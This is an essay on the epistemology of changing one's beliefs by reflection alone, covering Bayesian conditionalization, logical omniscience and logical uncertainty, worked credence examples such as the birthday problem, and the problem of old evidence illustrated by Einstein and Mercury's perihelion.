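# Large Changes of Belief from Reflection Without New Evidence: When They Are Rational

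## How thinking alone can change a belief

Reflection, meaning thinking that brings in no new observation of the outside world, can change a belief a great deal. An accountant goes back over figures she has had for a month and concludes that the firm will run out of cash by spring. A juror who was ready to convict lies awake thinking about the same testimony and by morning is no longer sure. Mathematicians usually change their minds this way, since a proof contains no observations, and so do many philosophers and theoretical scientists. When such changes are rational, and how large they can reasonably be, are questions for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. These questions are awkward because the most developed theory of rational belief seems to leave no room for such changes.

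### Credence and evidence

That theory is Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A person with credence 1 in a claim is certain that it is true, a person with credence 0 is certain that it is false, and a person with credence 0.5 considers it equally likely to be true or false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. One requires a person's credences at any single time to behave like probabilities, so that her credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, add up to 1. A common defence of this norm appeals to betting. Suppose a person has credence 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false, and bets accordingly. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if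 it is false. She then spends $105 and gets back $100 whether the claim is true or false.

The other norm, conditionalization, governs how credences change. When a person learns some evidence E, her new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Suppose Ana has posted a letter to a friend and has credence 0.2 that it got lost. If it did, no reply can come. If it arrived, she thinks there is a one in four chance that the friend will take more than two weeks to answer. Two weeks pass and Ana hears nothing.

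| Possibility | Ana's credence on posting the letter | Her credence after two weeks of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, so no reply | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Arrived, no reply yet | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Arrived, reply within two weeks | 0.6 | 0 |

The silence rules out the possibility in the last row, so its credence drops to 0. The other two credences sum to 0.4, and Ana multiplies both by 2.5 to make them sum to 1 again. They stay equal because silence is just as likely if the letter is lost as if her friend is slow. Her credence that the letter is lost rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

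The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. Ana began with odds of 1 to 4 that the letter was lost, and multiplying by 4 makes the odds even. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

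Suppose that Ana spends an evening thinking about the letter, and no news comes. Taken literally, conditionalization does not apply here, because it is a rule for responding to evidence. Bayesians usually treat such an evening as one on which she learns something trivial, for instance that the letter either arrived or did not. This rules out no possibility, so the rescaling multiplies every credence by 1, and Ana should end the evening with the credences she started with.

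*Don't Stop Believing*, a paper defending the idea that rationality constrains beliefs across time, states a general norm called "diachronic evidentialism", which forbids a person to change her beliefs or credences except in response to evidence she has just gained. The paper describes the norm as fairly strong and adds that one can accept some rules for belief over time without accepting this one. Defenders of the norm have offered arguments based on betting losses and on accuracy.

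In ordinary life, the norm seems right about some changes of belief and wrong about others. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard compares two history enthusiasts who have studied the rival accounts of how the aviator Amelia Earhart died. For the first half of June, Tom believes that she died in a plane crash. Then he goes over the evidence again, and for the rest of the month he believes that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran switches between the two accounts every day. Neither gains or loses any evidence about Earhart, so both violate the norm. Something is clearly wrong with Fran, but Tom seems fine, and people tend to think better of someone who occasionally reconsiders than of someone who never does.

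In *Continuing on*, Titelbaum (2020) asks what goes wrong when a person's beliefs change while the evidence stays constant, and suggests that the change undermines processes, such as reasoning, that necessarily take time. If so, a person who jumps from one opinion to another without reasoning is easier to criticize than Tom.

### A hidden coin and a digit of pi

The norm works best for questions that only observation can settle. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that an onlooker knows. The onlooker could be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input might depend on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see. Or the onlooker might have all the information needed, but the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the onlooker has not worked that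 out.

A starting credence of 0.5 is sensible in both cases. Thinking can't reveal how the coin fell, so someone whose credence in heads rises to 0.9 by thinking alone has made a mistake. But she can calculate the digit, given a formula and enough patience, and her credence that it is even should then go to 1 or 0. That is the largest possible change from 0.5, and she makes it without observing anything new about the world.

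Garrabrant and colleagues call doubt about the coin empirical uncertainty and doubt about the digit logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Most practical questions involve both. A household estimating its tax bill may be missing a receipt and may also not have added up the receipts it has.

Standard probability theory can describe the doubt about the coin but not the doubt about the digit. The reason is a simple rule. If A implies B, then every possibility in which A is true is also one in which B is true. The credence in B therefore already contains the whole of the credence in A, and cannot be smaller:

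Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B.

If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, it could not have been anything else, because pi has the same digits in every possible situation. In logic, A implies B when A cannot be true while B is false, so every claim, including 1+1=2, would then imply that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it, and is certain that 1+1=2, so it must also be certain of the 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the perfect Bayesian certain of that, and its credence in 7 must be 0. Most people, if asked, would say there is a one in ten chance of a 7, but the theory rules out that answer in either case.

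Philosophers call this requirement to be certain of every logical truth logical omniscience. It is built into the standard model of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that this model identifies what a person believes with the set of possible situations in which the belief is true. Every theorem, however easy or hard, is true in all possible situations and so picks out the same set. The model therefore cannot represent someone who is sure of one theorem and unsure of another. Real people are often in that position, and they can miss even theorems of elementary logic.

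Garrabrant and colleagues date recognition of this difficulty to at least 1950, in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. In 1967 another statistician, Leonard Savage, noted that to comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without ending in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the problem is entirely general, and he and later authors proposed repairs.

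### Ideal thinkers and bounded ones

One can defend the theory as a description of an ideal thinker, who has nothing left to work out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may be unsure *which* game he is playing, but for any given game he already knows what every sequence of button presses would produce. As he plays, he rules out the games that do not fit what he sees on the screen, and conditionalization describes this process exactly. Between observations his credences stay the same because they already reflect anything he could find out by thinking, so the norm against changing one's mind without new evidence hardly restricts him.

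Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so she cannot start with a complete list of possibilities and rule them out one by one. Emmy is a bounded reasoner, a thinker with limited time, memory and computing power. At any moment, she has not worked out some of the consequences of her beliefs. When she works one out and changes a credence as a result, she does reasoning that Alexei never had to do.

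Every human being is in Emmy's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology reports a defence of the ideal of logical omniscience, which is that physicists learn a good deal from a block sliding on a frictionless plane and add the friction afterwards. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a theory of how people change their minds by thinking alone has to study what the ideal leaves out. It has to cover logical learning, which means coming to know, by proof, calculation or argument, a consequence of what one already knows. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, report wide agreement that assuming logical omniscience gets in the way of studying logical learning, and they judge that Bayesians still lack a satisfying way to do without the assumption.

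Computer programs, even fast ones, are also limited in how much they can compute. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove a required statement about it. Such a program may exhaust its computing budget before it finds a proof. If it can only record "proved" or "not proved", it has learned very little from the search. A program that could assign something like a probability to the unproved statement would have more information for deciding whether to cooperate.

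### What "no new evidence" can mean

The norm forbids a change of credence without new evidence, but "new evidence" is ambiguous, because some evidence bears on the question itself and some on how well a person has been thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the difference with Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges, does the sums and concludes that she does. Her readings do support that conclusion to a degree of 0.99. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this height get such sums right only half the time.

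Aisha's altitude gives her higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable her own thinking is, but it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Tiredness and bias can also be sources of higher-order evidence. Most evidence is not higher-order. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of an updated weather forecast, which can make yesterday's credence in sunshine inappropriate today without suggesting that anyone reasoned badly yesterday.

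Aisha got her higher-order evidence from outside, by checking her altitude. A person who only thinks also gets some, because she finds out how many steps her argument needs, whether she has already had to correct one of them, and how often she has changed her mind. Fran learns nothing about Earhart in June, but by the end of the month she has learned a fair amount about herself. A great deal of reflection involves "no new evidence" if the phrase means no new evidence about the question, but hardly any does if it means that the thinker has learned nothing at all, even about herself.

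The norm is also unclear about calculation. Suppose someone works out the 87,653rd digit of pi and becomes certain of it. She obeys the norm if the result of her calculation counts as evidence, but violates it if only observations of the world count. Nobody thinks she should keep giving each possible digit a one in ten chance, so a defender of the norm has to either stretch the word "evidence" or restrict the norm to thinkers like Alexei.

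### Insight and motivated drift

Thinking can change a credence in several ways. A person may work out something that her beliefs already imply, as the accountant does with her figures. She may notice for the first time that a fact she has long known supports a theory. She may think of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth. Or she may reassess the same evidence, as Tom does, and weigh it differently.

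Any of these can be an insight, which is a change of belief caused by finding a consideration that does support the new belief. Suppose that during her evening of thinking Ana connects two facts she already knew: her friend goes away every August, and it is August now. If the letter arrived, two weeks of silence is now less surprising, with a probability of, say, one in two instead of the one in four she had assumed. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and her credence that the letter is lost should fall from one half to one third.

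Motivated drift is a change of belief that occurs because wanting a conclusion, or leaning towards it, affects what a person searches for, keeps or checks. Suppose the letter contained a photograph that Ana cannot replace, so she very much wants it to have arrived. She thinks of her friend's new job and of how long her friend's letters always are, and she feels better. It does not occur to her that she may have copied the address from an old envelope. Her credence that the letter did not arrive falls to one third or lower.

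In both versions of the evening, Ana has observed nothing new, her credence has fallen, and she can give reasons that are true, though possibly incomplete. The versions differ in how she arrived at those reasons. The two processes can also occur together, since a wish may prompt a search that turns up a good reason. Ana's hopes for the photograph, for example, might have made her remember about August.

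## Working out what one's beliefs imply

The simplest way to change a belief by thinking is to work out something that follows from what one already accepts. The birthday problem, a standard exercise in probability, shows how large such a change can be. Nadia is about to teach a class of 23 people she has never met, and she wonders whether any two share a birthday. She assumes that there are 365 equally likely birthdays and that one person's birthday is no guide to another's. She guesses that the probability is 23/365, or about 6%, but then she calculates it and gets 50.7%.

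It is easier to calculate the probability that all the birthdays differ. The first person can have any birthday. The second has a different one with probability 364/365. Two dates are then taken, so the third person avoids both with probability 363/365, and so on up to the 23rd person, who has to avoid 22 dates:

364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365 ≈ 0.493.

The probability that at least two people share a birthday is 1 minus this, or 0.507. Nadia's guess was roughly the probability that someone in the class was born on one particular day, such as Christmas Day. But any two people can match, and 23 people form 253 pairs.

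Nadia's odds on a shared birthday have gone from about 1 to 15 to roughly even. An observation would need a likelihood ratio of about 15 to move them that far, and she has observed nothing about her class. She is now sure of the arithmetic but about as unsure as possible whether two of these 23 people share a birthday.

Conditionalization, as usually stated, can't describe what Nadia did, because it starts from credences that obey the laws of probability. Hers did not, since her assumptions already implied a probability of 0.507 while her credence was 0.06.

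### The accuracy argument

One argument that her guess was irrational appeals to accuracy, and a smaller example makes it easier to follow. A friend who is fond of multiples of 3 writes down a whole number. Nadia has credence 0.3 that it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and 0.3 that it leaves remainder 2. Someone then asks her whether the *square* of the number leaves remainder 1. She has not thought about squares, and again says 0.3.

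A little algebra shows that Nadia has made a mistake. The square of 3k + 1 is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and the square of 3k + 2 is 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. So the square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 whenever the number is not a multiple of 3, and her credence in the claim about the square should be the sum of her other two credences.

The Brier score can measure how much less accurate the mistake makes Nadia's credences. It is the mean squared difference between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The table compares Nadia's credences with an alternative set that does add up.

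| Remainder of the number | Score of Nadia's credences (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Score of the alternative (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.347 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.080 |

The alternative scores better whatever number the friend wrote. Philosophers call a set of credences accuracy-dominated if some other set is more accurate in every possible case. For a wide family of accuracy measures, credences avoid being dominated if and only if they obey the laws of probability. Those laws require logical omniscience, so anyone who is not logically omniscient is accuracy-dominated and, according to the argument, irrational.

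Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. Nobody doubted that a person who is right about all of logic is more accurate than one who isn't, but Dogramaci argues that an accurate belief need not be rational. For example, someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing of any proof has an accurate belief but not a rational one.

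A different reply is that "every possible case" can be read to include cases Nadia cannot yet rule out. Until she does the algebra, one such case is that the number leaves remainder 1 and its square does not. No such number exists, but she doesn't know that. In this case her own credences would score 0.223 and the alternative 0.280, so as far as she knows, the alternative is not a sure improvement. She would also be more accurate if she were certain of the number her friend wrote, and nobody thinks her irrational for lacking that certainty.

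### Ruling out what cannot be true

This reply rests on an idea from Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967). Skipper and Bjerring explain it as replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. Roughly, a claim is personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. Her credences must be coherent across the cases that are personally possible for her. For instance, once she knows that two claims exclude each other, her credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of her credences in them. Coherence does not require this before she knows that they exclude each other.

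Hacking was mainly concerned with credences at a single time. Philosophers who later developed the idea added a rule for learning that treats a calculation like an observation. The thinker eliminates the cases it rules out and rescales her credences in the remaining ones. The table below divides Nadia's credences about the number among the six cases she cannot rule out before doing the algebra.

| Remainder of the number | Does the square leave remainder 1? | Before the algebra | After the algebra |
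|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | No | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The algebra rules out three cases. Nadia's credences in the other three add up to 0.5, so she doubles each of them. Her credence in the claim about the square rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and her credences in remainders 1 and 2 each fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

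The birthday problem works the same way if Nadia has credences about the answer to the calculation. Suppose she was 97% sure that the answer was about 5%, and 3% sure that it was about 50%. Her credence in a shared birthday was then 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 6%. The calculation rules out the lower answer, so her credence rises to about 50%. This is ordinary conditionalization, applied to a claim of arithmetic. (Daniel Garber had earlier used credences in logical claims to explain how long-known facts can support a new theory.) Conditionalization does not determine how she should set her initial credences. Garrabrant and colleagues derive such numbers from prices in an imaginary market for unproved claims.

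Even if logical ignorance can be rational, people can still have a reason to calculate. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that a thinker who updates by conditionalization never expects free information to make her decisions worse, and expects a benefit if the information might change her decision. When information takes time, effort or money to get, she should weigh that against the expected benefit.

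Suppose someone offers Nadia a bet that costs £2 and pays £10 if two people in the class share a birthday. She would refuse at a probability of 6%, and she would still refuse if the calculation gave 5%. If it gave 50%, she would accept and expect to gain £3. She thinks there is a 3% chance of that result, so by her estimate the calculation is worth 9 pence, and she can reasonably skip it. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, it would be worth £90, and skipping a few minutes' work would be foolish. A thinker who could calculate instantly and without effort would never have a reason not to, which is why logical omniscience makes sense as a norm for such a thinker.

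The theory has at least two weaknesses. One is that the split in the table above was one of many that fit Nadia's credences. Other splits would take her credence in the claim about the square anywhere from 0 to about 0.43. None would take it to 0.6, where most people would put it. They would say Nadia had a reason for her opinion about the remainders, namely her friend's taste in numbers, while her 0.3 for the square was a careless guess that she should throw away. The rule gives her no way to do that, because it treats all her old credences as equally serious.

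The theory's other weakness is that its requirements are very easy to meet. Skipper and Bjerring cite Ellery Eells's objection that a person counts as rational as long as she is unaware of her own incoherence. Dogramaci raises a similar objection to Robbie Williams, whose theory is based on whatever might be true as far as the thinker is concerned. A logic student may follow a correct proof, accept every premise and still say that the conclusion might be false. If her saying so makes it a possibility for her, she has broken no rule, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A defender can answer that the student ruled out that possibility when she followed the proof, whatever she says afterwards, but this works only if something other than her own opinion determines what she has ruled out.

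### Counting the steps

A standard of rationality cannot require people to respect all the obvious consequences of their beliefs and excuse them from the rest, as Elga and Rayo (2021) prove in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Suppose A obviously implies B, and B obviously implies C. A person who respects both steps has Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) and Pr(B) ≤ Pr(C), so she also has Pr(A) ≤ Pr(C). The same holds for a chain of a thousand steps. Long proofs consist of easy steps, so a person whose credences respect every easy step at once also respects conclusions that nobody would call obvious.

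Skipper and Bjerring conclude that a theory should describe what a person can reach by reasoning, not require that she has already reached it. Their model takes a set of inference rules and a number n, the most steps she can carry out. It divides her credence among situations, some of them impossible. An impossible situation is a list of sentences, which may contradict each other. When she reasons, she may add to each list anything that follows from it in at most n steps, and the longer list keeps the probability of the old one. If B follows from A within n steps, she can reason in a way that makes her credence in B at least as high as her credence in A. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow" in one step.

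This avoids the problem with chains, because two stretches of n steps can add up to more than n steps. The birthday calculation takes 21 multiplications and a subtraction. With n set at 10, Nadia reaches the twelfth person in one stretch and has to continue from there later.

The model cannot use the standard definition of credence in A given B, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B, because an impossible situation may contain A and B but not "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring therefore separately count the situations that contain both sentences. A more serious problem for a theory of changing one's mind is that reasoning only adds sentences to the lists. Nadia's credence in a piece of arithmetic can go up but never down, because her wrong guess stays on the list even after she derives the right answer.

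Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a person who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities, and they doubt that a formal theory should pick out the useful inferences.

### Rules for reasoning with credences

Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, tries to say when people should draw an inference. On this view, a credence is rational if the reasoning that led to it followed correct rules. The rules permit a person to adopt new credences based on her present ones and what she knows about how the claims are related. Under one rule, someone with credence x in p and credence y in q given p may adopt credence xy in "p and q". Another permits someone who knows that exactly one of a set of claims is true to make her credences in those claims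 add up to 1.

These two rules are enough to solve the birthday problem. Nadia's credence that the first two people have different birthdays is 364/365. Given that they do, her credence that the third person's birthday differs from both is 363/365. She multiplies these to get her credence that all three birthdays differ, and continues in the same way for each further person. The result is her credence that everyone has a different birthday, and she subtracts it from 1 to get her credence that at least two people share one.

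The rules are permissions because nobody has a duty to work out everything. A permission becomes a requirement when a person is interested in the question or ought to be. Dogramaci takes this condition from the philosopher Gilbert Harman and uses it against David Christensen, who defends logical omniscience as an ideal. Christensen imagines a hiker, Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but not confident that she is in danger. She is clearly making a serious mistake. Christensen thinks that a person who got rid of all such mistakes would be logically omniscient. But Kelly has good reason to care whether she is in danger, while most people have no reason to care about most theorems. The example therefore supports only a duty to draw inferences that matter, which is much weaker than Christensen's ideal.

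The account also explains how a credence, such as 1/10 that a particular digit of pi has a certain value, can be rational before a calculation and irrational after it. The rules don't determine which credence to change. A person who knows that one claim implies another may raise her credence in the conclusion or lower her credence in the premise, and Dogramaci admits to having no general answer about which to do. The choice is easy in the birthday case because Nadia trusts her assumptions and the multiplication far more than her guess. But when a valid argument leads to a conclusion that seems absurd, people with the same evidence can all follow the rules while some become more confident in the conclusion and others less confident in the premises.

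### A mind in fragments

Elga and Rayo observe that people can use a piece of information for one purpose but not for another. Someone who cannot name an English word ending in "mt" may answer at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. They therefore model a thinker as having several sets of credences, one for each kind of situation she may be in. Each set is coherent by itself, so ordinary decision theory applies to it. A thinker acts rationally if she does what is best according to the set for her present situation.

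In this model, thinking consists of attending to one thing after another. When a thinker attends to some sentences, the obvious logical connections between them become available to her, and she conditionalizes all her sets of credences on that information. In one example, Dr Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first he thinks it might well be true. He looks at a small part of it to see when that part would be true, then at larger parts, until he sees that the whole sentence is false and declines the bet. Choosing what to think about next is also a decision, and he can compare its likely benefit with the effort.

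The model works less well with numbers. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with an example in which a card player has credence 4/52 that the next card is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart and 1/52 that it is both. Once she has the sentences "it is an ace" and "it is a heart" in mind, the simple version of their model requires her to have credence 16/52 that the card is an ace or a heart, although an ordinary person would need a moment to do the sum. Nadia's guess raises the same problem. Any set of credences that treats all arrangements of 23 birthdays as equally likely already gives 0.507 to the arrangements with a match. Her 6% fits the model only if she did not treat the arrangements as equally likely, or if she was unsure what the words "share a birthday" mean.

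### Is the result of a calculation evidence?

These theories differ on how Nadia gets to 0.507 and, more fundamentally, on whether she gets there by gaining new evidence. The developed version of Hacking's theory and the fragmented model both suggest that she does. In both, she learns something that rules out possibilities and conditionalizes on it, so she respects the norm that credences should change only in response to new evidence.

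A defender of this view has to say what the new information is about. Elga and Rayo hold that a thinker conditionalizes on information about words such as "and" and "or", which could have worked differently. They consider the objection that some mistakes are not about words. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege built a system for mathematics that turned out to contain a contradiction, and he seems to have been wrong about mathematics itself. Elga and Rayo agree that he was, but answer that a belief belongs to a person's whole collection of credences, so it need not match any single set of them.

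On the opposing view, the facts Nadia had at the start already supported 0.507, and the calculation only let her see this. Dogramaci discusses Declan Smithies's view that everyone has justification for every logical truth, including those too hard for anyone to reach. Dogramaci is unsure whether support extends that far, but insists that having support for a belief differs from holding it rationally. A person who has read a good study on the benefits of coffee has support for believing that coffee is healthy. If she ignores the study and believes coffee is healthy because she likes it, she does not hold the belief rationally. Dogramaci also quotes Julia Staffel, who observes that people often reason from one credence to another without new evidence, and that conditionalization does not apply to such cases.

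If the calculation gave Nadia new evidence, her guess of 6% may have been a reasonable credence until then. On the other view, the calculation only revealed what her evidence already supported, so 6% was wrong all along, though she may have had a good excuse.

The two views also differ over mistakes. Suppose Nadia miscalculates and gets 30.7%. If whatever a calculation seems to show counts as evidence, she has followed her evidence perfectly, and so has anyone who talks herself into a conclusion she likes. Those who count results as evidence therefore need to add that the result must be correct, or at least come from a reliable method. The opposing view needs no such condition, since the facts never supported 30.7%, so it is better for judging a change of mind that has already happened. It is less helpful to Nadia before she calculates. Knowing that her evidence supports some figure she has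 not worked out does not help her decide whether to work it out, whereas her credences about the possible results do, as the bet showed.

On either view, if ten friends redo Nadia's arithmetic and all get 50.7%, their agreement should make her surer that she multiplied correctly. It gives her no reason to raise her confidence in a shared birthday above 50.7%, because none of them knows anything about the class that she didn't know before.

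## Seeing a new connection or a new possibility

Nadia's calculation changed her credence in what she calculated. A calculation can also change a person's credence in a theory about the world, by showing that the theory accounts for a fact they already knew. The standard example concerns the planet Mercury.

### Einstein and Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but astronomers had known since 1859 that a small part remained. By Einstein's time they estimated this remainder at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5 (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), and Newton's theory could not explain it. In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, that it should be 43 seconds. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*,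 reports that the result gave Einstein heart palpitations. His confidence in the theory rose, although he had observed nothing new about Mercury.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining this. Let H be the theory and E the known fact. The laws of probability give

Pr(H given E) = Pr(H) × Pr(E given H) / Pr(E).

A scientist who is already certain of E has Pr(E) = 1 and Pr(E given H) = 1, so the right-hand side is just Pr(H), and conditioning on E changes nothing. Much the same problem remains if the scientist is only nearly certain. With a credence of 0.99 in E, conditioning on E could raise a credence of 0.2 in H to 0.202 at most. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Glymour's other examples include Copernicus, who argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had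 already established.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for general relativity, even though physicists took it into account long ago. Perhaps it is because someone who did not know about the orbit would become more confident in the theory on learning of it. The second is why Einstein's confidence in the theory rose in 1915. Imagining someone ignorant of the orbit does not help answer this question, because Einstein already knew about the orbit when his confidence rose.

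### Learning that a theory implies a known fact

Garber answers that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that H entails E (call this claim T). A logically omniscient thinker would have known T as soon as he considered the theory, so he could never have discovered it. A real scientist who builds a theory specifically to yield E also knows from the start that it does, and her initial credence in the theory already reflects this.

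Garber first considers a rule that anyone who learns T should set Pr(E given H) to 1. This fails for old evidence because Pr(E given H) is already 1. Garber therefore prefers to conditionalize on T, which requires a credence in T below 1. To allow this, Garber compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator instead of a robot that knows all of science. The user enters only the claims that matter for her problem, and the calculator treats each of them, including T, as a single unit with no internal structure. As in Hacking's theory, she can then be unsure of T and still be coherent. Garber also requires anyone certain of both H and T to be certain of E.

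Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in H. She thinks T has probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false.

| Possibility | Before the calculation | After learning T |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and implies E | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| H is true and does not imply E | 0.08 | 0 |
| H is false and implies E | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| H is false and does not imply E | 0.72 | 0 |

Learning T removes the possibilities in which H does not imply E. Her credences in the remaining possibilities add up to 0.2, so she multiplies each by 5, and her credence in H rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If she had instead found that H does not imply E, her credence in H would have fallen to 0.1.

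The probability of T depends on whether H is true, even though a theory has the same implications either way, because the physicist does not yet know what those implications are. If general relativity is true, its figure for Mercury should match the observed 43, unless something else, such as unseen matter near the Sun, also disturbs the orbit. If the theory is false, it could yield almost any figure, and a match would be a coincidence.

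Suppose a person's credences in H and T both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Garber proves that, apart from some trivial cases, there are infinitely many coherent ways to fill in the rest of her credences so that she is certain of E and learning T makes her more confident in H. But reversing a few signs in the proof gives infinitely many coherent ways in which learning T makes her *less* confident. Garber has therefore shown that Einstein's reaction could be coherent, but not that a reasonable person should have reacted that way.

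### When the discovery should raise confidence

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey gives an example in which discovering that a theory implies a known fact should lower our confidence in the theory. Suppose a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, a change in the colour of light as it moves away from a massive body. A theory of acupuncture that has consequences for starlight probably contradicts itself, and a contradiction implies every statement.

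Jeffrey contrasts this with Newton, who presumably expected his theory of gravity to explain the tides before he knew the details of how they behave. Jeffrey and several colleagues worked out that learning that a hypothesis H implies the truth about some subject, such as the tides, should make a person more confident in H if two conditions hold. She must not already be sure that H implies nothing false about the subject, and learning only that H implies *something* about it must not make her more doubtful of H.

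The physicist's numbers show why. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that H implies some definite figure for Mercury, and learning only this would leave her credence in H at 0.2. Then her credence that H is true and implies a figure is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. A true theory cannot imply a false figure, so if H is true, the figure must be right. Her credence that H is false and implies a figure is 0.48, which she divides into 0.08 for the right figure and 0.40 for a wrong one. When she learns that the figure is right, she rules out only the 0.40, all of it for possibilities in which H is false. Her credence in H becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), which is again 0.6.

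Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, doubts that we should stay as confident in a theory after learning that it has more implications. Karl Popper held that a theory with more consequences is *less* probable, because it has more ways to be wrong. Newton may have had good reason to work on a theory with consequences for the tides, but that is not yet a reason to believe the theory. The objection is fair, and Jeffrey's condition probably holds for only some theories.

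Sprenger also repeats an objection by John Earman. If a scientist thinks H is as likely to imply E as to imply that E is false, Jeffrey's condition requires her credence in H to at least double when she learns T. Her credence therefore cannot have started above one half, and it is hard to see why old evidence should never support a theory that is already probable. But a scientist who is confident in H should not think the two implications equally likely. If her credence in H is 0.9, and would stay there on learning that H implies either E or its negation, she should then be at least 90% confident that H implies E.

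Later versions of the approach do not require H to entail E. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson consider whether H adequately explains E and whether its closest rival does. They assume, roughly, that H is more credible in every case where it explains E than in any case where it does not, whether or not the rival explains E. It follows that learning that H explains E should raise confidence in H. Howson replies that a scientist's background knowledge already settles what counts as a satisfactory explanation. If H satisfactorily explains E, a coherent scientist must therefore be certain from the start that it does, which brings back the assumption of logical omniscience.

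In Sprenger's own solution, a scientist who does not yet know E should, under certain conditions, be more confident in H given both E and T than given E alone. One condition is that H and T together make E certain, which Sprenger later relaxes to very probable. Another is that if H is false, whether H implies E has no bearing on whether E is true. These conditions are plausible, but it is hard to say what a physicist in 1915 would have believed without knowing about Mercury's anomaly, which had influenced astronomy for half a century. Einstein also knew about the anomaly when his confidence rose, so this solution has the same drawback as the imaginary ignorance that Garber set aside. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's are either unsound or poorly motivated.

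### The orbit or the calculation?

Howson rejects the whole approach. Physicists, including Einstein, took Mercury's motion itself to confirm general relativity. Garber says the confirmation came from T, a fact of logic and, when spelled out, a fact of arithmetic. Howson finds it bizarre that arithmetic could confirm a theory of gravity.

Howson instead leaves the knowledge of E out of the calculation and asks how probable each theory makes E. General relativity gives E a probability of about 1. Newton's theory does not account for the extra 45 seconds of arc, which is nine times the margin of error, so it gives E a tiny probability. The likelihood ratio in favour of general relativity is therefore enormous.

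A large ratio is not enough to justify belief, as another of Howson's examples shows. Someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and then proposes the hypothesis that the coin would give exactly the observed frequency of heads *and* that most of the moon is made of green cheese. The result has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis, far higher than if the coin is fair, but the hypothesis deserves no belief because it was absurd to begin with. Howson thinks general relativity deserved a reasonable starting credence because it was simple and unified. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar view that the theory was too concise to contain hidden adjustments to fit Mercury.

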